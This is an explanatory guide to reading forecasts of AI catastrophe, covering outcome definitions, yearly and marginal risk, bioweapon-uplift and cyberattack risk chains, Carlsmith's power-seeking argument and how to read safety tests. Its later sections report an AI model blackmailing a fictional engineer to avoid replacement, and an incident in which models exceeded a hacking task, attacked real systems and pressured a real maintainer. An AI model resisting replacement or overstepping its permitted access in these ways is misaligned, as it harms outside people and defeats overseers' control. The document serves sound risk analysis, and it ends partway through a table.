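The institute describes its catastrophe question as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another. If an AI early-warning system mistook a flock of birds for missiles and a president launched a nuclear strike in response, the war would certainly be AI-related, but people could argue about whether AI directly caused it. Some panellists wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the non-AI dangers as substantial and separate, so a panellist from each group might expect the same war but count it differently.

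A useful test is whether the harm would have happened as soon, and been as bad, without the AI. The wording can also limit which causes count. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, excludes a deliberate attack with a model that works perfectly. Even so, the site's users put the chance at 80% in early 2025, probably because the question requires only $1 billion of damage, a hundredth of LEAP's figure.

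### The date

If the yearly risk r stays constant, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A 10% chance over ten years therefore means a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. If that yearly risk continued, the chance would reach 23% over 25 years and 55% over 75. Dividing by the number of years is close enough for small probabilities but misleading for large ones. A 50% chance over ten years means a yearly risk of 6.7%, but dividing gives 5%.

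These calculations are a quick way to check whether two people agree. Hubinger's figure is more than 10% within a decade, and the LEAP experts' figure is 10% by 2100 if progress is rapid. Spread evenly from now to 2100, the LEAP figure is about 0.14% a year, roughly a seventh of Hubinger's rate. The outcomes also differ, since Hubinger was talking about everyone dying.

The yearly risk may well change, though. AI systems become more capable, defences improve or decay, and the danger may be concentrated in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence. The LEAP answers suggest that the experts expect the risk of the largest disasters to change over time. In the rapid scenario, their medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year afterwards. In the slow scenario, the risk is about 0.02% a year until 2030, rises to about 0.05% and then falls back. For the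 smaller event of 50 deaths or $100 billion, they thought that if it happens by 2050, it is as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies a steady risk of close to 4% a year. All these rates come from medians of rounded guesses, so only the broad pattern means much.

Leaving out the date makes such comparisons impossible. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The question had no deadline, so someone expecting disaster this decade and someone expecting it in the twenty-third century could both have said 5%, even though a government would need to respond to them very differently. Reporting the result as a 5% chance of extinction also leaves out disempowerment,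 which the question included.

### The conditions

The 10% in the table assumes rapid progress by 2030, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. To get an overall probability, a reader has to weight the risk in each scenario by how likely that scenario is. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists about three similar scenarios. On average, they gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress lies between the 2% for slow and the 10% for rapid, the overall risk is between about 3% and 7%. This is a rough calculation that mixes two groups of respondents, and the economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Someone who now gives rapid progress a 50% chance, moderate 40% and slow 10% would get 6% to 9%.

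Even in the "slow" scenario that Karger and colleagues used, by 2030 AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that parts of this baseline are themselves contested.

The institute summarised the gap between the scenarios as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the ratio is about 12, although the absolute gap is less than one percentage point. A newspaper could choose whichever number suited its story, so it is best to print both probabilities.

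A fivefold gap does not mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because worlds in which AI advances rapidly may also have fiercer rivalry between governments or weaker regulation, and these could raise the risk by themselves. The institute says only that its scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the added risk. Its forecasters did say that rapid progress adds to the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. But to learn how much they think a slowdown would help, someone would have to ask them to imagine one with everything else at the start unchanged.

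### Total risk or added risk

Some harms, such as criminals breaking into computers, existed long before chatbots. For these, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase that AI causes, often called marginal risk, in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

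The increase in risk from a new model, or its marginal risk, depends on the baseline the forecaster chooses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that people use the idea of marginal risk inconsistently. A company can compare its new model with a world without AI, with its competitors' models or with its own previous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing each model only with existing ones can hide a steep rise in total risk. If each release raises the risk by 10%, each step looks modest, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level.

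Subtraction works less well for rogue AI, since *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline without AI. The LEAP results don't give added risk directly either. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% for an AI-related one. Some of the wars and pandemics counted in that 10% might have happened without AI, and AI might also prevent some disasters, so the added risk could be well below 10 percentage points.

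### Kinds of harm

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. It puts loss of control under malfunctions. Loss of control is worth separating from ordinary malfunctions, because a forecaster can count only the ordinary ones.

| Kind of harm | Example | Natural comparison | Hardest thing to fix |
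|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A criminal uses a model to write malware | Similar attacks without AI | Whether the attacker needed the model |
| Ordinary malfunction | A model gives a patient false medical advice | Errors by doctors or older software | How much harm the error did |
| Loss of control | AI systems escape human control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly | None | What happens to people afterwards |
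| Gradual social damage | Reliance on AI weakens people's critical thinking | The trend before AI | AI's share of the cause, and the date |

Some of the labels have more than one meaning. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so a bioweapon could count as a systemic risk under the Act, while Bengio and colleagues would classify it as malicious use. "Loss of control" can also mean that people hand over so many decisions that they no longer control events, even though no machine resists them. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat it partly under human autonomy. Even active loss of control, where a machine does resist, varies in severity, so an estimate of its probability is not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

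The kinds of risk also overlap, so a speaker should not add up their probabilities. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, assuming nobody adds new protections. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more if the 18 risks were independent, but one event could fulfil several forecasts. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities".

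Kasirzadeh draws another distinction, between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive one, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligence ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society until it can't absorb the next shock. Her example is set in 2040, when manipulation, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have been making each other worse for years. The final shock might be modest, and an observer who looked only at that shock might not blame AI. A question about deaths within five years would cover the collapse if it killed enough people, but not the long decline before it.

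Forecasters can make a claim about gradual damage testable by tying it to something that other people already measure. LEAP used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The panel also forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecasts for 2031 are $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Anyone will be able to check these forecasts against the FBI's totals, but a critic who blames AI for a rise will still have to show how much of it AI caused.

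## Tracing how the harm would happen and combining the steps

Once a speaker has fixed the outcome and the date, they can write down what would have to happen first and estimate each step separately. If a harm requires events A, B and C in that order, its probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and a longer chain continues in the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1% of its answers about medicines, half of the people who receive a wrong dose take it, and a tenth of those come to serious harm. The chance that one such answer does serious harm is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000.

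The middle figure has to be the share of people who follow wrong advice. People might follow 80% of the chatbot's advice overall but less of its wrong advice, because they notice that some wrong doses look odd. A forecaster who used 80% would then overstate the risk. For every step after the first, the forecaster has to assume that the earlier steps have happened and ask what else would probably be true.

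A pharmacist who disagrees with the result can now say which number is wrong. This works only if each step is an event that someone could in principle observe. "AI becomes dangerous" is a poor step because nobody could tell when it had happened. The writer should also say whether each figure is based on a record of past cases, an experiment, expert judgement or a guess. A guess is acceptable if the writer labels it as one and gives a range.

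### AI help with biological weapons

The chain by which AI might help someone start an epidemic can be divided into six links.

| Link | What has to happen | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone decides to cause an epidemic | Past plots and attacks |
| Access | They obtain materials, and a model that will help them | Suppliers' checks on customers, tests of models' safeguards |
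| Uplift | The model gives them an ability they lacked | Trials comparing people with and without a model |
| Success | They produce and release a working pathogen | The record of earlier weapons programmes |
| Spread | The disease passes from person to person | Epidemiology |
| Response | Health services fail to contain it | Past epidemics |

Uplift is how much using an AI model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. A skilled attacker might not need that help, so the chain in the table leaves out epidemics that would have happened anyway. The risk that AI adds is the chance of an epidemic with the model available minus the chance without it.

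*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the expected yearly casualties from a chain like this by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the casualties if it does. It argues that even very large help with planning may barely raise the chance of success while the physical work stays hard. The chance of completing every step can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest one. In an invented example, 40% of attackers have a workable plan, 1% of those succeed in the laboratory, and half of the resulting pathogens spread, so 0.2% of attempts succeed. A model that gave every attacker a workable plan would raise this to 0.5%, while one that raised success in the laboratory from 1% to 10% would raise it to 2%.

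But small gains at several steps compound. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) divides the path to a biological attack into seven steps and concludes that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of them easier. It cites a 2020 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, who showed that easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the chain. If help from AI raised the chance of passing each of four steps from 50% to 70%, the chance of passing all four would rise from about 6% to 24%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also acknowledges that automated laboratories may turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can solve more easily.

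AI could also change how many people attempt an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) therefore assesses the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of catastrophic terrorism separately, and gives a confidence level for each way AI might affect them. It assigns low confidence to the possibility that AI will help attackers coordinate. It also notes that recent research on biological weapons suggests a greater danger than earlier studies found, although the studies that disagree used different methods and measured different outcomes.

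### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on uplift in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The experiment took place in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. The staff judging the results did not know which group anyone was in.

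The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

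Other measures were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. Even so, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

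A null result (no statistically significant difference) is weak evidence of no effect when few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial gives stronger evidence about the absolute success rate. If four people in 77 succeed, the true rate for such people is unlikely to exceed about 13%, so mid-2025 models clearly did not enable most novices to do this work within eight weeks.

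The trial provides little evidence about later models. AI companies have released several generations of more capable models since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. They also did not test trained biologists, who can write better questions and recognise a wrong answer but need less help. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. But an attacker could also take more than eight weeks and work with other people.

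A journalist could fairly write that access to the leading models of mid-2025 did not measurably increase the share of novices who completed a set of virus-making tasks, though it seemed to help them get further. Claims that AI does not help people make bioweapons, or that a current chatbot can turn anyone into a virologist, would go well beyond the evidence.

### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

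Even a precise measure of uplift would cover only one of the steps that lead to harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about all the steps together. The outcome they asked about was a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people.

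| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with new safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row were protections against people tricking models into helping, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders. Experts thought these would remove most of the added risk. An honest warning based on this study would include both the fivefold rise and the expected effect of the safeguards.

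Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. But the risk may not have risen to 1.5%, because o3 was one of the models that novices could use in the laboratory trial, and they did no better on the main measure than people without AI. The experts may have been right about the danger of a model that good at virology, but they may also have assumed a closer link between a model's score on a written test and beginners' skill in the laboratory than the trial found.

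In a follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's main result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the real figures. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half did not change their estimate, and nine raised it.

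The change was small because the forecasters thought that other steps mattered too. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%, or to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A tenfold increase in novices' success, from 5% to 50%, went with roughly a fourfold increase in the risk of an outbreak. This is reasonable because the outcome includes laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, and a novice who can make a virus may not want to release it.

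### Models with many numbers

Engineers who assess nuclear power stations have long combined chains like these in quantitative models. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to do the same for AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance that an attempt succeeds is calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step of the attack.

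They first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI, using past cases and reports on real attackers. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two tests of hacking ability. For one scenario, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, which is called a Delphi study. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts. Finally, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the range an expert had given and multiplied the values together. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

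In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the AI of the time than without it. No single factor explained the increase in all seven. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about the probability of success. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift than the human experts, and were more certain of their answers.

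These results describe what people and language models believe, since nobody measured how much AI increased real losses. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they published so that other experts could identify where they disagree. The models are already useful for that. For example, a security company that accepts the estimated number of attackers but doubts the damage per attack knows to collect data on damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that such models can show defenders which step in an attack is the bottleneck. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out SaferAI's approach in full, describes the field as "still in its infancy".

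### Carlsmith's six steps to losing control

Forecasters have far less evidence about AI that escapes human control, but the same method can at least show what someone believes. The best-known attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. A capable AI that makes plans and understands the world would therefore have a reason to gain and keep power, and to resist people if its goals conflicted with what they wanted. Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070.

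Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). In the table, each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and the running product is the chance that every step up to that point happens.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
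|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
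| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was 0.2%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, even though they thought the first three steps were about twice as likely to happen together as he did. Their lower estimate comes from the later steps. Given the first three, Carlsmith put the chance of the rest at about 25%, and the superforecasters' figures imply 0.5%. Further argument about when advanced AI will arrive would not close this gap. They would need to discuss whether people could stop a failure that had already cost a trillion dollars.

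Part of the gap also comes from how people define existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last step as largely an ethical question, because someone might think a future run by machines could still be good. Anyone who counts every permanent loss of human control as an existential catastrophe can drop that step, which leaves estimates of 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

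In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the individual steps, so readers cannot tell what changed his mind. Small changes could account for it, since raising the two 65% figures to 75%, the 80% to 92% and the two 40% figures to 46% brings the product to just over 10%. When Carlsmith entered the lowest and highest values he found plausible, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He considered the particular number less important than laying out the argument so that people could disagree with it productively.

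### Does splitting the story make the answer too low?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a misleadingly small number.

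One surprising result doesn't prove the method wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky also explains how the error arises. People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, partly because they have learned to fear overconfidence. Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, and a forecaster's estimate for each step is 10 percentage points too low. If all the steps are equally likely, the error in the combined estimate grows with the number of steps.

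| Number of steps | Correct figure for each | Forecaster's figure for each | Forecaster's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 71% | 61% | 37% |
| 6 | 89% | 79% | 24% |
| 12 | 94% | 84% | 13% |

A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Carlsmith knew of this danger, so he restated his argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check because he was already used to his earlier numbers and had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

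It is more informative to ask people directly for the overall probability and compare it with the product of their estimates for each step. The superforecasters' direct answer was 1%, five times the product of their median answers. Multiplying medians can distort the result, so splitting the question into steps may not account for the whole difference. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, describes a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk in which the gap was smaller. Their average direct estimate of catastrophe if advanced AI is built was 23.2%, and the product of their average answers for each step was 18.7%. Both comparisons fit Yudkowsky's prediction that splitting lowers the answer, but neither shows which answer is closer to the truth.

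Defenders of the method reply that its errors are avoidable. Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that people frozen after death could be revived. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before calling the approach a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Carlsmith adds that a direct guess can also be biased, because it can hide how many things have to happen. A vivid account of an AI takeover can feel likely even when it depends on a dozen separate events.

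Because of this objection, forecasters should check the product against a direct estimate, but they should still break arguments into steps. If the two estimates differ a lot, they should look for the step responsible before choosing between them.

### Steps that rise and fall together

Yudkowsky thinks the most serious error is failing to update on the earlier steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is easy, each of three steps towards disaster has a 10% chance. If it is hard, each has a 90% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying these averages gives 12.5%. The correct figure is 36.5%, because each step that happens makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, which raises the chance of the next step.

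The forecaster who multiplied 50% three times got the wrong answer by forgetting that the first step is evidence about the second. If AI is easy to control, the chance of all three steps is 0.1%, and if it is hard, the chance is 72.9%. The average is 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second also happens, the chance of the third rises to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the same 36.5%.

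Real steps are seldom this closely linked, but several of Carlsmith's probably depend on common causes. If companies are reckless enough to release AI that seeks power, they may also be slow to respond when it starts doing damage. Forecasters can guard against the error by naming these causes and estimating the whole chain separately for each case, as in the example.

### Several routes to the same harm

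A chain gives the probability of one route to a harm. If three independent routes each have a 5% chance of causing the same harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The chance is usually lower when the routes share causes, because they tend to happen together or not at all.

Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for the risk from power-seeking AI, since a system might, for example, seize power even though nobody had a strong incentive to build it. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure leaves out deliberate misuse of AI by people, so it isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI.

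*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith asks what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, rather than what must happen for the world to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. It compares this with a similar complaint by Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see many ways to fail. The change of framing can greatly change the estimate. If survival requires five things to go right and each has an 80% chance given the others, the chance of survival is 33% and of catastrophe 67%.

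This version has the same weakness in reverse, because an alarmed forecaster can add requirements for survival as easily as a sceptic can add steps to disaster. Each requirement has to be necessary. If people can fail to align an AI and still switch it off, alignment and the ability to switch it off are alternatives, and forecasters shouldn't multiply the two probabilities as though both were essential. They can check for mistakes by writing the argument in both directions, because at least one list is wrong if the probabilities of survival and disaster don't add up to 100%.

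### What to do with very wide uncertainty

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* objects instead that estimates like Carlsmith's conceal how uncertain each step is. The essay uses the survey of 42 people to simulate thousands of forecasters, taking each forecaster's answer for each step from a separately chosen random respondent and multiplying the answers together. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and high answers to the other steps can't make up for it because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Most of the simulated forecasters therefore ended up with a low risk. The essay concludes that the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3%, and gives a best estimate of 1.6%.

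The best estimate is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability into odds (10% becomes 1 to 9), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of probabilities, and converts the result back into a probability. Very low values pull this average down a long way. The earlier three-step example shows how much the result depends on the method, even when the underlying opinions are the same.

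| How the forecaster combines the opinions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Multiply the steps within each theory, then average the two results | 36.5% |
| Average each step across the theories, then multiply | 12.5% |
| Choose a theory at random for each step, multiply, then take the geometric mean of odds | 3.2% |

Choosing an answer at random for each step assumes that whether AI is easy to control at one step is unrelated to whether it is easy to control at the next. This again ignores common causes, which seems to have affected the results. When the essay's author later kept each respondent's own answers together, the geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, but the ordinary mean rose from about 10% to about 17%.

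The choice of average matters more. In the random version of the example, half of the combinations carry a risk below 1%, so the risk could easily be very small. But an insurer who covered the disaster for a premium of 3.2% of the loss should expect to lose money, because the ordinary mean over all the combinations is 12.5%. The ordinary mean is the right figure for someone who has to bet or buy protection without learning more. The geometric mean can sensibly summarise a group of forecasts, but it does not show that the risk people face is lower.

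The essay is more persuasive when it recommends spending more to find out whether the risk is high or low, since that would be worth more than a slightly better average. The survey also suggests which step to study. Respondents who called themselves experts gave an average probability of 75.9% that an AI which had gained the means to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity, while the average for all respondents was 57.0%. The two averages were much closer for the other steps. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differed by the largest factor on that step, at 40% and 5%, so studying whether people could still contain such a system would be more useful than producing another estimate of the total risk.

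## Saying what a test or an incident shows

Most evidence about individual steps comes from tests of AI models and from incidents in which a model did something its operators had not intended. Reports of a striking result often leave out the conditions that produced it.

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its Claude Opus 4 model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. In 84% of runs of one version of the test, it threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic had deliberately left it only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and reported that the model tended to use milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when they were available. Many headlines left out these conditions and described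 an AI that blackmails people who try to switch it off. It is also wrong to say that Anthropic told the model to blackmail the engineer.

Six questions help to place a finding like this one.

| Question | Answer for the blackmail test |
|---|---|
| Did someone build the situation, or did it arise in ordinary use? | Anthropic invented the company, its staff and the emails |
| What could the model reach, and which safeguards were on? | An email account containing the compromising messages |
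| How often did it happen? | In 84% of runs of one version |
| Compared with what? | Earlier Claude models, which did it less often |
| Did harm follow? | No, because the engineer did not exist |
| Does it hold for newer models? | Each new model needs its own test |

An artificial test can still be useful. Engineers crash cars into walls to learn what a collision would do to the passengers, not how often collisions happen. The 84% is likewise evidence of what Opus 4 would do when cornered, but almost no evidence of how often a customer would meet such behaviour. Reassuring results need the same scrutiny. The biology trial with 153 novices, for example, tested only models from mid-2025.

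### Claude Mythos Preview and the hacking "leap"

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* restated the announcement in strong terms, saying the model had found and exploited, on its own, unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped" and wanted to know the test conditions and how humans were involved.

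Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) made this argument much easier to follow by splitting Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview in two. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then work out how to exploit it, and Anthropic had said the model was much better at both.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen standard tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Even the low end of that range is a real jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

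Some sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored about the same. Epoch AI found that these sceptics were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. Two people can therefore quote genuine scores and reach opposite conclusions, so a writer should give the model's version as well as its name.

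The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use of its models, so people were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

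The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. The AI model Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good. But this is only one case, and an unusual one, since curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world and may have had few flaws left. A better comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and budget. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

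The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. Its write-up, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a "step up" in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Tom Quinn reported on the trade site Digit that AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The tests therefore don't prove either that banks are at risk or that they are safe.

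In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism, put himself at "50/50" on the question in his title. This was admirably open, but "cyber capabilities" covers two skills, and he gave one number for both. On Epoch AI's evidence, one could think it very unlikely that Anthropic overstated the jump in exploitation and still be at even odds about the other skill.

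A jump in one skill also does not necessarily mean a jump in general ability. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June. METR found the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, though the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

### The incident of July 2026

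In late July, UK AISI was comparing a new simulated computer network for testing hacking skills with one it already used. It ran seven models on the two networks and gave each model a challenge to solve inside them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models went beyond that task in 10 of 122 runs and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

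The setting was only partly artificial, since the network was simulated but the maintainer was a real person. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible within its limits, although the institute saw similar behaviour in some runs with correct instructions.

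The software developer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. The institute wrote that it had not expected the behaviour to go so far or be so severe. These reactions depend on what each had expected, and neither measures how dangerous the behaviour was.

Most of the behaviour came from one model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports it in 9 of that model's 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44. If the Mythos 5 runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. But some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and even this range is too narrow. The institute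 also counted 19 separate actions, but calling them "nineteen attacks" would give the wrong impression, because most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

Anthropic has searched its own records for comparable cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, all during hacking tests with a misconfigured internet connection. The rate of such cases depends heavily on which total they are divided by.

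| Records searched | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
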